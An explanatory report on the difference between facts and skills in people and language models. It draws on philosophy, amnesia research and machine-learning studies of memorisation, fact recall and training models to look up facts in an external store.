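# Facts and skills: what AI knowledge can be kept outside a model's weights

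## What separates a fact from a skill?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, after which it can answer questions about history, translate, draft contracts and write software. People often say that such a model "knows" things. Here, "knows" means only that the model reliably gives right answers or does a task well, and leaves open whether it has anything like human understanding.

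Part of what a model knows is stored in its weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. A model often has many billions of weights, and a single weight generally does not correspond to a single fact or rule.

The model also uses its context, which is the text and other input available while it answers, such as the user's question, the conversation so far and any attached documents. Changing the context doesn't change the weights, and a new conversation starts with a new context.

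Retrieval means fetching text from outside the model and placing it in the context. Typically, a search program searches an external store for passages relevant to the question and adds them before the model starts to answer. An external store is a database or document collection, such as a company's product manuals or an encyclopedia, that the model uses instead of relying on its weights.

To externalise knowledge, developers arrange a model's training so that the knowledge is kept in an external store and not in the weights. This takes deliberate work because a model trained on a document in the ordinary way may learn some of its content, even if a copy is also in a database. Data filtering, a related technique, removes documents or passages on a subject before training so that the model does not learn them.

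A store is attractive because its owner can control what it holds, for example by correcting a wrong date in one record, withholding a hazardous protocol from most users, or deleting someone's home address. Withholding matters most when the concern is uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with a model's help than without it. But this control extends only to knowledge that can be put in a store. A date clearly can be, but it is much less clear that the ability to write fluent prose, a clinician's judgment, or a programmer's sense of where a bug probably is can be. These may exist only as trained parameters.

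### One product, four forms

The product 47 × 86 is 4,042, and there are at least four ways to get it.

The answer to an arithmetic problem on two numbers can be looked up in a table. A table covering every pair of two-digit numbers needs 90 × 90 = 8,100 entries, which would fit in a thick pamphlet. Three-digit numbers need 810,000 entries and ten-digit numbers need about 81 billion billion, so lookup soon becomes impractical as the numbers get longer.

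A reader can also work out 47 × 86 by following written steps: multiply 47 by 80 to get 3,760, multiply 47 by 6 to get 282, and add the two. Half a page of instructions covers numbers of any length. But they are useless to a reader who doesn't already know the single-digit products, or can't carry a digit or follow instructions in order.

A calculator gives the answer to someone who knows neither the multiplication table nor the method for multiplying. That person still has to notice that the problem calls for multiplication and type the right numbers.

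And a practised person, or a suitably trained model, may simply produce 4,042 with no instructions in view.

"47 × 86 is 4,042" is declarative knowledge, knowledge that something is the case, which a sentence can state. Knowing how to multiply is procedural knowledge, which can take two forms. One is a written procedure, such as a half page of instructions for multiplying that a reader can follow. The skill files that developers now give to AI agents, which are packages of instructions for a class of tasks, are largely written procedures. The other form is a trained skill, such as a practised ability to multiply. For a model, this means an ability that it has through its weights, with no instructions in the context.

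So whether knowledge is a fact or a procedure doesn't determine whether it is kept inside or outside a model's weights. A recipe is a procedure written on paper, while many language models store the capital of France in their weights. Early AI researchers took roughly this view. The neuroscientist Larry Squire recalls in a memoir, Squire (2020), that they regarded declarative and procedural knowledge as two equally useful ways to represent information. Philosophers and psychologists have given reasons to doubt that the difference is only one of representation. If it were, anything a model can do could in principle be put in an external store, and the choice would come down to convenience.

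### Knowing how and knowing that

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle drew the classic distinction in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He attacked what he called the intellectualist legend, the view that knowing how to do something amounts to knowing certain truths about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out several of his arguments.

The most famous argument is a regress. Suppose that doing anything intelligently requires first considering a proposition about how to do it. Considering a proposition is also something people do well or badly. To do it well, they would first have to consider another proposition, and so on, so nobody would ever act.

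Ryle adapted another version from Lewis Carroll. A student understands the premises of an argument and understands the conclusion, but cannot see that the one follows from the other. The teacher adds the premise that if those premises are true, the conclusion is true. The student accepts this and still does not see it. More premises of the same kind do not help, because he lacks the ability to draw an inference. This version bears most directly on external stores, because retrieved text supplies more premises and the system still needs the ability to use them.

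Ryle also pointed out that a stupid player of a game would not become a clever one just by being told any list of truths. He wrote that the two kinds of knowledge are acquired differently: "Truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated."

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in *Knowing How* (2001) that knowing-how is a kind of knowing-that. Against the regress argument, they argued that people often use knowledge without deliberately considering it. A driver who brakes at a red light does not first decide to contemplate the proposition that the light is red. Their positive case is based on grammar. "Mary knows how to play the piano" has the same grammatical structure as "Mary knows where her piano is", and knowing where the piano is means knowing a true answer to a question. On this view, knowing how to swim means knowing, about some particular way of swimming, that one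 could swim that way.

An obvious counterexample is a pupil whose instructor points at a swimmer and says "that is a way you could swim too." The pupil believes this, and it is true, but the pupil still can't swim. Stanley and Williamson answer that the pupil knows the right proposition but does not grasp it under a "practical mode of presentation". Critics find that phrase obscure or suspect that it is just know-how under another name. The philosopher Carlotta Pavese has tried to make it more definite by comparing it to a computer program. On her account, grasping a task practically means having it broken down into operations one can already carry out. Her version seems the most useful here because it implies that whether a skill can be written down depends on what the reader can already do. The half page on multiplication, for example, is enough only for a reader who already knows the single-digit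 products.

The dispute is still open, and Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, describes the 2001 proposal as highly contested, with newer theories on both sides. But it matters less than one might expect for the question of what a store can hold. Opponents of Stanley and Williamson object that Mark can give John the knowledge that Turin is in northern Italy by telling him so, but cannot make John a swimmer by telling him how to swim. One reply that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records is that some propositional knowledge does not pass from person to person by testimony. Someone who gives this reply accepts that a sentence about swimming is not enough to pass on knowledge of how to swim, even if that knowledge is knowledge of a truth.

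### What people know and do not say

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for what people know but cannot put into words. The term now also covers knowledge that people use but have not put into words, even if they could, which causes a good deal of confusion.

Many everyday examples are of the first sort, knowledge that could be written down but wasn't. *Tacit Knowledge Extraction via Logic Augmented Generation and Active Inference* (Lamazzi, Gangemi and colleagues, 2026) starts with a recipe that tells the cook to whisk the eggs until stiff peaks form. The writer assumes that the cook will use only the whites and has a bowl and a whisk. Similarly, a repair guide may say to tighten the screws without mentioning a screwdriver that fits them. The researchers prompt language models to fill such gaps in repair instructions and to give a reason and a confidence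 score for each addition. These missing details are easy to put into words. The researchers also count force, timing and alignment as tacit knowledge, but it is less clear that a sentence could convey those.

The sociologist Harry Collins has done the most to distinguish these cases. He began with a 1974 study of how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser, and later identified three kinds of tacit knowledge in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (Collins, 2010).

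Relational tacit knowledge goes unstated because someone is keeping it secret or because an expert does not realise that a newcomer needs to hear it. With effort, people can write all of it down, at least a piece at a time.

Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the human body and brain, and the standard example is balancing on a bicycle. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a later reply to reviewers, Collins holds that this knowledge too can in principle be made explicit. A text could therefore fully describe how a rider balances. An engineer might build a balancing machine from that description, but a person who read it would still have to practise.

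Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community. Riding a bicycle through traffic and speaking a language properly both draw on it. Collins gives the example of a master baker. Machines can take over much of the work, but the judgment of how much a loaf can vary and still be acceptable depends on the people who eat bread. He thinks nobody can make this kind of knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", meaning that no series of small steps from present knowledge leads there.

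Language models complicate that last category. Collins lists the rules of language among the things a community holds, and models trained on a community's writing now use language fluently. He denies that machines have knowledge at all, because they do not share human social life. One way to reconcile his category with the models' fluency is to say that a large body of text can carry collective knowledge as training material, even though no passage in it states that knowledge as an instruction. If so, whether text can carry a piece of knowledge depends on whether the text is consulted or learned from.

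Collins also observes that the three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together and feel the same to the learner. When a newcomer can learn a technique only by spending time with someone who has it, the newcomer can't tell from this alone whether they needed to develop a physical skill or just hear something that nobody thought to mention. Disputes over tacit knowledge in biology laboratories center on this ambiguity.

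### Learning without remembering the lessons

Evidence that facts and skills differ in the human brain came from people with amnesia. In 1953 a surgeon removed tissue from both temporal lobes of a patient known as H.M. to relieve his epilepsy, and afterwards H.M. could form no new lasting memories of facts or events. In 1962 the psychologist Brenda Milner reported that he had nevertheless learned to trace a star while watching his hand in a mirror. He improved over three days, though each day he didn't remember having tried it before. Gabrieli, Corkin and colleagues later found that H.M. kept the skill for a year (*Intact acquisition and long-term retention of mirror-tracing skill in Alzheimer's disease*, 1993).

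This also holds for skills that don't depend on movement. In 1980, Neal Cohen and Larry Squire showed that amnesic patients learned to read mirror-reversed words at a normal rate while remembering little of the task or of the words they had read. They concluded that learning procedures is different from remembering facts, and Squire mentions Ryle as the precedent. *Cognitive foundations of organizational learning* gives another example of a mental skill, that of an interpreter who translates speech as it is spoken.

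A later experiment by Squire's group comes closest to the multiplication example, because it held the content fixed and varied only the form. Participants learned eight pairs of objects, with one object in each pair marked "correct" underneath. Healthy volunteers memorised the answers in three sessions. Two profoundly amnesic patients, E.P. and G.P., needed 36 and 28 sessions, more than a thousand trials. They also reached 95% correct, though they never recognised the task. The experimenters then put all sixteen objects together and asked participants to move the correct ones to one side. The volunteers again scored 95%, while the patients scored 56% and 50%, about the same as guessing. The eight answers would fit on an index card, but the patients had learned them as a habit that worked only when the objects came in the original pairs. Two patients is a very small sample, but the difference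 in scores was large.

In *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, Stanley and the neurologist John Krakauer (2013) argue that H.M.'s case supports a clean split between facts and skills much less than textbooks suggest. H.M. needed verbal instructions at the start of each session before he could do the task. Practice improved the precision of his movements, which they call motor acuity, but a real skill such as tennis also requires knowing what to do and when. In this report's terms, the experimenter supplied the facts through H.M.'s context each time, and he retained only the motor acuity.

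Neuroscience News' *How a Woman With Amnesia Defies Conventional Wisdom About Memory* describes a more recent case that supports the same conclusion. L.S.J. lost much of her general knowledge, including which artists had made famous works, but kept facts tied to her own skills in art, music, flying and driving. Squire himself replaced the two-way scheme in the 1980s with one that had several categories, because so many different kinds of learning survive amnesia. The evidence shows that the brain can retain a practised skill without any memory of the lessons, but not that a whole expert task is purely fact or purely skill. Whether language models divide along similar lines needs separate evidence, because this evidence concerns brains.

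### From stated rule to fast procedure

In the early 1980s the psychologist John Anderson, who also drew on Ryle, gave an account of how facts become skills. A beginner holds the rules as statements, recalls them one at a time and works out what each requires. This is slow and takes up most of the beginner's attention. With repetition, steps that always follow one another merge into one, and the facts the beginner had to recall become part of that step. Someone who multiplied by 86 all day would stop recalling that 86 is 80 plus 6. Eventually the person acts as soon as they see the situation, and may no longer be able to recite the rule.

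The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that an expert responds to thousands of special cases and follows no rules, even unconsciously. In a passage that Stanley and Krakauer quote, he compares rules to training wheels. A cyclist who no longer needs training wheels has taken them off, and it would be odd to say that they had become invisible.

The disagreement affects what a store can hold. If Anderson is right about a trained skill, it began as a written procedure, and someone could in principle recover the text and give it to a reader who works more slowly. On Dreyfus's view, no text of manageable length captures the skill. Each is probably right about some skills. Long multiplication fits Anderson's account well, while the baker's ability to recognize an acceptable loaf looks more like what Dreyfus had in mind.

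### Unwritten and unwritable

Knowledge that nobody has written down may therefore still be possible to write down, and the usual signs do not show whether it is. An expert who cannot explain a technique may just be bad at explaining, since, as the philosopher Jerry Fodor observed, knowing how to do something and knowing how to explain it are separate abilities. Years of apprenticeship do not prove that knowledge cannot be written down either, because Collins found that some advice goes unspoken even though it could be stated.

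The same caution applies to a model's weights. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, distinguishes between a rule that an observer can extract from a network only with much interpretive work and a structure that guides the network's behaviour but that no one could describe even in principle. In either case, an outside observer sees the model get the answer right but can't readily tell why.

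When we test whether knowledge can be written down, success is also more informative than failure. If a reader who lacked a skill can do the task after reading instructions, the knowledge can be written down, at least for readers with that much background. If the reader still can't do it, the knowledge may be impossible to write down, the instructions may be poor, or the reader may lack a more basic ability that the writer took for granted.

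## Do language models store facts and skills differently?

A language model's design does not separate facts from skills. Developers train all the weights together on a single task, predicting the next piece of text, so the model learns the capital of France and the method for long multiplication in the same way. If it stores them differently, the difference arose during training, and researchers have had to look for it indirectly.

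### What extra parameters buy

If facts and skills used a model's weights in the same way, the same balance between model size and amount of training data should suit both for a given amount of computation. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of text. With 6 × 10^18 operations, a developer can train a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, or a model with 1 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens.

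Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, found that recalling facts and programming need different balances of model size and training text. They trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 operations, and measured how much probability each model gave to the right answers on 19 datasets. Nine held questions to answer from memory, such as trivia and exam questions, and ten held programming tasks. The researchers formed their hypothesis on about half of the datasets and checked it on the rest. On every question-answering dataset, the best model for a given compute budget was larger than it would be under the usual rule for general text, while on every programming dataset it was smaller and trained on more text.

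This could have been caused by the mix of training text, about 58% of which was rich in facts and only 20% of which was code. So the team varied the fact-rich share from 22% to 85% and the code share from 11% to over 80%, and trained 16 models on each version. For both facts and code, the best model size increased with the share of relevant text. But at equal shares, the best model for question answering was still larger than the best model for code, and its size rose faster as the share increased.

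Their explanation is that facts are harder to compress than skills. Sorting programs have a lot in common, but knowing the population of Oslo barely helps predict the population of Lima. Each fact therefore needs some storage of its own, and models can hold an estimated maximum of about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

The team varied the mix only at the smallest budget, because doing so at every budget would have meant training well over a thousand more models. They used code as a stand-in for reasoning so that they didn't have to define reasoning. Code is an imperfect stand-in, because a programmer also has to remember library function names and each language's syntax. The datasets that covered many programming languages seemed to favour larger models than the Python-only datasets did. That would make sense if a model stores the syntax of a rare language much as it stores a rare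 fact, but Roberts and colleagues could not test the idea properly on their held-out datasets.

### Which training documents matter

A year earlier, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had approached the question by estimating how much individual training documents affect a model's answers. The direct test is to remove a document, retrain the model and compare the answers, but doing this for millions of documents would take too much compute. They instead estimated the effect of removal with influence functions, which compare the direction in which a document pushes the weights with the direction that would make the answer more likely. The calculation also corrects for how sensitive the model's predictions are to changes in each direction.

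They scored 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, for two models from the company Cohere with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. The mathematical questions were simple: two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line between two points, and linear equations.

The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, whose questions were more obscure. For the mathematical questions, the figures were about 7% and zero. The researchers found answers to individual steps in lower-ranked documents for 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, so the answers were not simply missing from the sample. The influential documents instead contained worked solutions to similar problems with other numbers, or descriptions of the method.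 For 16 of the 20 slope problems with the smaller model, and all 20 with the larger, the top 100 documents included code or a formula for finding a slope.

In mathematics, a document that helped with one slope problem also tended to help with the others, whereas most factual questions each depended on different documents. This looks a lot like Ryle's distinction between truths a teacher can tell a pupil and procedures the pupil has to practise.

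Ruis and colleagues discuss another possible explanation. They scored only a sample of the training text, which may have missed the documents that supplied the mathematical answers. They think this is unlikely for sums with small numbers, which are common. They also left out the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions, and their method covers only some of a model's layers.

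Later researchers have intervened in training or in the weights, which gives stronger evidence than estimating influence. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) describes models first trained on sequences generated by simple algorithms. These sequences contain no facts about the world, but specific kinds of sequence improved specific algorithmic reasoning abilities. Training can therefore put at least some simple skills into the weights without also adding facts.

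### Cutting out the memorised part

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) at the company Goodfire tried removing what a finished model had memorised and checked which abilities survived. They worked on an ordinary model, whereas other developers build models with removable parts from the outset.

Their method depends on the loss, a number that measures how badly a model predicts a piece of text. A small change to the weights in one direction may hardly affect the loss, while an equally small change in another raises it sharply. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises in a given direction.

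For a single memorised passage, the curvature is high in a few directions, because a slight change along them is enough to spoil the recitation. But these directions differ between passages, so each one matters for very few passages and looks almost flat when the curvature is averaged over a large body of text. Directions that matter for many texts stay curved. Memorised material should therefore be in the directions that are flat on average.

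To find them, the researchers ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. For each block of weights, they recorded the input signals and the gradients at the output, which show how a change in the output would affect the loss, and found the main patterns in each set. Every pairing of an input pattern with an output pattern is one component of the block, and multiplying the strengths of the two patterns gives an estimate of that component's curvature. They kept the most curved components, which together made up 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. They did this in three of the model's 32 layers.

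Before the edit, the model could complete 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages word for word. Afterwards it could complete 3.4%. Other abilities fell by very different amounts:

| Type of task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
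| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Editing the model harmed its arithmetic more than its memory for facts, which is surprising because most people would call arithmetic a skill. In one word problem about sheep in three cities, the edited model set out the same working as the original and correctly reached 20, 80 and 160, but gave their sum as 220 instead of 260. It seems to have kept the method but become less reliable at recalling basic arithmetic facts. Its score on evaluating true-or-false expressions rose from 76% to 81%.

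Merullo and colleagues cannot say why. A model of this size may have memorised many sums, or it may calculate them with precise mechanisms that it rarely uses for other text. Either would look flat when averaged across many texts.

The losses varied just as much between kinds of fact. Accuracy on the largest city in a country barely changed, while accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78% relative to the original. In general, accuracy fell most for the rarer kinds of fact.

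The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, and the researchers warn that memorised material may come back with further training. All the language results come from one family of fairly small models.

### Facts that a model has but cannot produce

A wrong answer, which has so far counted as a missing fact, can also mean that the model has the fact but fails to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Google, separated the two cases. It tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the club where the band Oasis played its first gig, with ten questions about each fact.

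The study counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the Wikipedia text that leads up to it, either by continuing the text or by answering a question placed after it. The model had to be right in more than half of its attempts. The study counted a fact as known only if the model passed four questions without that text. For example, two questions asked where Oasis first played, in different words, and two asked which band first played at that club.

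Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them when they had to answer immediately. When they could think first, by generating intermediate text before the answer, the failure rate fell to 11–12%.

Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% from the most-visited. But it directly recalled only 63% of the rare facts it had encoded, against 85% of the popular ones. Models also did worse when a question reversed the order in which Wikipedia gives the information, although they could pick the right answer from a list equally well in either direction. This resembles how the amnesic patients knew the correct objects only in their original pairs, though the resemblance is limited to behaviour.

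Increasing model size improved encoding more than recall. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model had not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures made up a growing share of the errors. The larger models stored more facts, as the results of Roberts and colleagues would suggest, but still did not recall them reliably.

Thinking let models designed for it recover 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Each fact takes only one step to state, so there was little to reason out, and Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mostly helps a model find facts it has already encoded. If so, recall is partly a skill, because the model needs both the fact in its weights and a way to reach it from the question, which it can apply to many different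 facts.

However, a fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. This stricter standard would produce some of the gap even if recall were no harder than completing the text. It can't explain why models struggle most with rare facts and reversed questions, because the researchers applied the same standard to rare and popular facts and compared the two directions separately. The 95–98% figure may also be lower for material more obscure than Wikipedia.

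A wrong answer is weak evidence that a fact has been kept out of a model's weights. The fact may still be there, and a better prompt or more thinking may bring it out.

### One mechanism behind many questions

These experiments don't settle what it means for weights to contain a fact, since no sentence about Oasis appears in the weights. Budding answers this question with the philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 account of tacit knowledge. Davies wanted tacit knowledge of a rule to require more than behaviour that happens to fit the rule, but less than a programmer having written the rule into the system.

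He set three conditions. First, the system's inputs and outputs must mean something. Second, inputs that concern the same thing must go through a common mechanism, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, travel to" lead to "Paris" by the same internal route rather than by two separately memorised ones. Third, those inputs must share some physical property that triggers the mechanism.

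Davies thought neural networks fail the last condition. The word "coffee" produces one pattern of activity in "drinking coffee" and a slightly different one in "a cup of coffee", so there is no single property for a mechanism to respond to. Budding replies that the patterns need only be similar. Language models represent words with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers, and in her view this is enough for the same mechanism to respond to them.

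Her evidence for a common mechanism is a 2022 experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a small part of a model's weights so that it would place the Eiffel Tower in another city. The model then gave the new location even when the prompt was reworded, and most unrelated facts stayed the same. If the model had memorised each wording separately, changing one should not have changed the others.

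However, Peter Hase and colleagues reported in 2023 that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well as edits where the fact seemed to be stored. If so, a successful edit does not show that the edited part produced the original answers, because the edit may simply have overridden them. This matters more once Davies's last condition is relaxed, because similar patterns could still take different routes through the network, and only editing experiments could show that they don't. Budding acknowledges the problem and calls the evidence preliminary.

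The Google results partly support her. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording in any of 104 statistical tests, as one would expect from a common mechanism. But the direction of the question did matter, so whatever links Oasis to the club works better in one direction than the other. The models seem to have something more general than a memorised sentence but less general than a person's understanding of the fact.

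### Two stores or a range?

According to Budding, facts and skills in a model are both mechanisms that turn certain inputs into suitable outputs, and they differ in how many inputs they cover. The mechanism for recalling the Eiffel Tower's location applies to a modest number of questions, while one for drawing logical inferences applies to an enormous number on any subject.

The experiments fit this better than they fit two separate stores. The Goodfire edit damaged arithmetic but spared logic, and it harmed common facts less than rare ones. If facts and skills had separate stores, arithmetic should have survived too, and common and rare facts should have suffered about equally. The strongest evidence for two kinds comes from Ruis and colleagues, but they compared isolated facts with textbook procedures, which are near the two ends of any range, and tested little in between.

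The case for a range is not conclusive either. Merullo and colleagues ranked weights on a single scale, from narrowly used to widely used, and such a ranking could hide two stores that each contain a mixture of facts and skills. Their scores also leave a wide gap between recitation and everything else. But the results do count against a boundary with all facts on one side and all skills on the other.

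This suggests that, in choosing what to move to an external store, the specificity of a piece of knowledge matters more than whether it is a fact or a procedure. The name of a company's chief executive is a good candidate because few other abilities are likely to depend on it. A very common fact may be harder to separate from the rest of what the model does. The abilities that the Goodfire edit hardly affected include answering from a supplied text, which a model must be able to do for an external store to be useful.

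## How much factual knowledge can be moved out of the weights?

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) at Cornell University have tried to keep specific facts out of a model's weights from the start of training. Their paper, *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, sorts knowledge by how widely it applies, much as Budding does. Its example is the sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15th, 1769 in Ajaccio, Corsica to Letizia Bonaparte". The general knowledge that every person has a mother, a birthplace and a date of birth helps with any other biography, while the date, the town and the mother's name in this sentence help with very little else.

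The team's models learn the general part and look up the rest. The researchers first called them large memory language models and now call them limited memory language models (LMLMs).

### Learning to look up Napoleon

The first step was to annotate the training text. GPT-4o, a commercial model, marked the facts in 1,000 documents. A smaller model learned from those examples and annotated a Wikipedia corpus of about 3 billion tokens. It turned each fact into an entry with three parts, such as "Napoleon, date of birth, August 15th, 1769", and inserted a lookup request just before the fact in the text. The entries became an external store of 54.6 million items.

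Unlike ordinary training, LMLM training does not score the model on predicting the values that come back from the store, so the model gains nothing by memorising them. This is called masking. LMLM training does score the lookup requests, so the model learns to write them just as it learns to write the surrounding text.

When the finished model writes a request, a search program finds the best match in the store and inserts the value into the context, and the model carries on from there. For the sentence about Napoleon, training would treat the pieces like this:

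| Piece of the training text | Does the model learn to predict it? |
|---|---|
| Napoleon was born on | Yes |
| Request for Napoleon's date of birth | Yes |
| August 15th, 1769 (returned value) | No |
| in | Yes |
| Request for Napoleon's place of birth | Yes |
| Ajaccio, Corsica (returned value) | No |
| to | Yes |
| Request for the name of Napoleon's mother | Yes |
| Letizia Bonaparte (returned value) | No |

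The model still has to put each fact into its own sentence, but it only needs to copy the fact from its context. Data filtering would remove the whole passage, so the model would also lose the practice in writing biography.

The team's later system is called Co-LMLM. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CO-LMLM*, give its masked loss as:

L(θ) = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁; θ), summed over every position t that is not in M

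Here θ stands for the weights, xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model gives that token based on the earlier ones. The negative logarithm is close to zero when the model gives the right token a high probability, and it grows as the probability falls. M is the set of masked positions, which add nothing to the sum. If Napoleon's birth date is masked, for example, failing to predict it doesn't increase the model's loss.

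Co-LMLM also changes how the model looks up a fact. The 2025 models had to write a request in words, and every fact had to fit the three-part form. Co-LMLM's store holds free-form phrases copied from the documents. When the model produces the marker that opens a lookup, the software reads the model's internal state at that point, which is a list of numbers, and returns the phrase whose own list matches it most closely.

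This works only if a fact and a request for that fact have similar lists. An annotator model therefore writes a question for each marked fact, such as "When was Napoleon born?" A second loss, weighted a quarter as much as the first, trains the model to make its internal state before the fact similar to its state after the matching question and different from its states after other questions.

### What the store adds

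The largest 2025 model, with 382 million parameters, scored 31.9% on FactScore, which measures the share of claims in a biography the model writes that a trusted source supports. A standard model trained on the same text scored 14.0%, and Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, scored 34.0%.

For Co-LMLM, Feldman and colleagues trained two models on Wikipedia, with 135 million and 360 million parameters, and a third, also with 360 million, on 90 billion tokens of educational web pages. They compared each with a standard model of the same size and design, trained on the same source text. They built one store from Wikipedia, with about 240 million items, and another from both Wikipedia and the web pages, with about 2.2 billion. The scores below are for the model trained on web pages, using the Wikipedia store.

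| Test | Standard model | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM with the store off |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified (hard questions with one short answer) | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| PopQA (obscure people and works) | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
| T-REx (completing a factual statement) | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| FactScore (biographies) | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

Even the 135-million-parameter Co-LMLM scored 18.2 on SimpleQA Verified. A standard model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 11 trillion tokens, scored 2.1.

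The larger store helped with text that Wikipedia covers poorly. With 2.2 billion items instead of 240 million, Co-LMLM was much better at predicting web pages held back from training. The extra items made its predictions very slightly worse on Simple English Wikipedia articles, presumably because they added wrong matches but few useful facts.

Feldman and colleagues point out that Co-LMLM's score of 21.7 on SimpleQA Verified is about level with GPT-4o-mini and above Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comparison favors Co-LMLM, because the benchmark is meant to measure what models remember and Co-LMLM had an encyclopedia to consult. A fairer comparison gives the standard model ordinary retrieval. With four short Wikipedia passages in its context, that model scored 15.3 on SimpleQA Verified and 33.9 on PopQA, both below Co-LMLM, but 42.5 on TriviaQA and 86.4 on T-REx, both well above.

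So a developer who only wants more correct answers can add retrieval to an ordinary model, but that model still stores the facts in its weights. The reason to externalise facts during training, as Co-LMLM does, is that this should keep most of them out of the weights.

### What is left when the store is off

To test this, Feldman and colleagues stopped the model from producing the lookup marker, so it had to answer from its weights. Its TriviaQA score fell from 36.9 to 9.2.

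That fall measures how much the model relies on its store. To judge how much is missing from the weights, we can compare 9.2 with the 18.6 scored by the standard model, which was trained on the same text with nothing to discourage memorisation. Without its store, Co-LMLM scored about half as well as the standard model on trivia and about two-thirds as well on T-REx. PopQA and SimpleQA Verified are of little use here, because the standard model did so badly on SimpleQA Verified that there was almost nothing to remove, and its PopQA score hardly differed from that of Co-LMLM without its store.

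Some of what survived is probably guesswork. One T-REx item asks the model to fill in the blank in a statement that Jaideep Sahni, born in 1968, is an Indian ___, and "actor" is a decent guess even without having heard of him. Some of it got in through annotation errors. Feldman and colleagues checked the opening passages of 25 documents, using Claude Opus 5 to do most of the labelling, and found that their annotators had missed 19 of 723 facts. At that rate, which is under 3%, roughly six million mentions across Wikipedia would have stayed in the text for the model to memorise. A few of the questions written for training also revealed facts.

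The test could also underestimate how much the weights store. Blocking the marker forces the model to write in a way it wasn't trained to, and Calderon and colleagues found that models often fail to recall facts they have encoded. Zhao and colleagues have more direct evidence, from facts about invented authors. A model soon learned to predict these facts well under ordinary training, but its predictions stayed poor throughout masked training, so it doesn't seem to have stored the facts and then failed to recall them.

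Oddly, all three Co-LMLM models still wrote more accurate biographies than the matching standard models with their stores off, as measured by FactScore. FactScore is the share of claims that are supported, so a model can raise it by making safer claims. Perhaps a model that never memorised the details also invents fewer of them. The 2025 model's score, however, fell to 12.8% with its store off, slightly below its standard counterpart's.

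### How much a small model could have memorised

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) estimates that a model can hold about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, and each further bit doubles the number of options. The researchers invented up to 20 million people and gave each a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. Because the choices were random, they could calculate how many bits a model needed to reach a given accuracy. They then trained models of many sizes and compared the bits stored with the number of parameters.

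Two bits per parameter is close to the best case. Models of every size and design tested stored about that much when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only about 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20, though labelling the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

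This gives a rough idea of what Co-LMLM's store saves:

- 360 million parameters × 2 bits = 720 million bits
- 720 million bits ÷ 240 million items = 3 bits for each item

Three bits can pick out one of eight options. Picking out one of the roughly 36,500 dates in a given century takes about 15 bits. If every item were as hard to guess as a date, the Wikipedia store would need 3.6 billion bits, or 1.8 billion parameters, which is five times what the model has. For the store with 2.2 billion items, the model would have room for only a third of a bit per item. Both comparisons assume that the model uses none of its weights for grammar or anything else.

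This calculation could be wrong in either direction. The store has a separate item for each marked mention, so many items repeat each other, and some are easy to guess, such as the nationality of someone with a Polish name. The true average is surely below 15 bits. Capacity might also be higher than 2 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues later estimated about 3.6, which would allow 5.4 bits for each item. On the other hand, most facts in ordinary text appear far fewer than 1,000 times. The standard model's score of 1.3 on SimpleQA Verified suggests that a model of this size retains very few obscure facts in practice.

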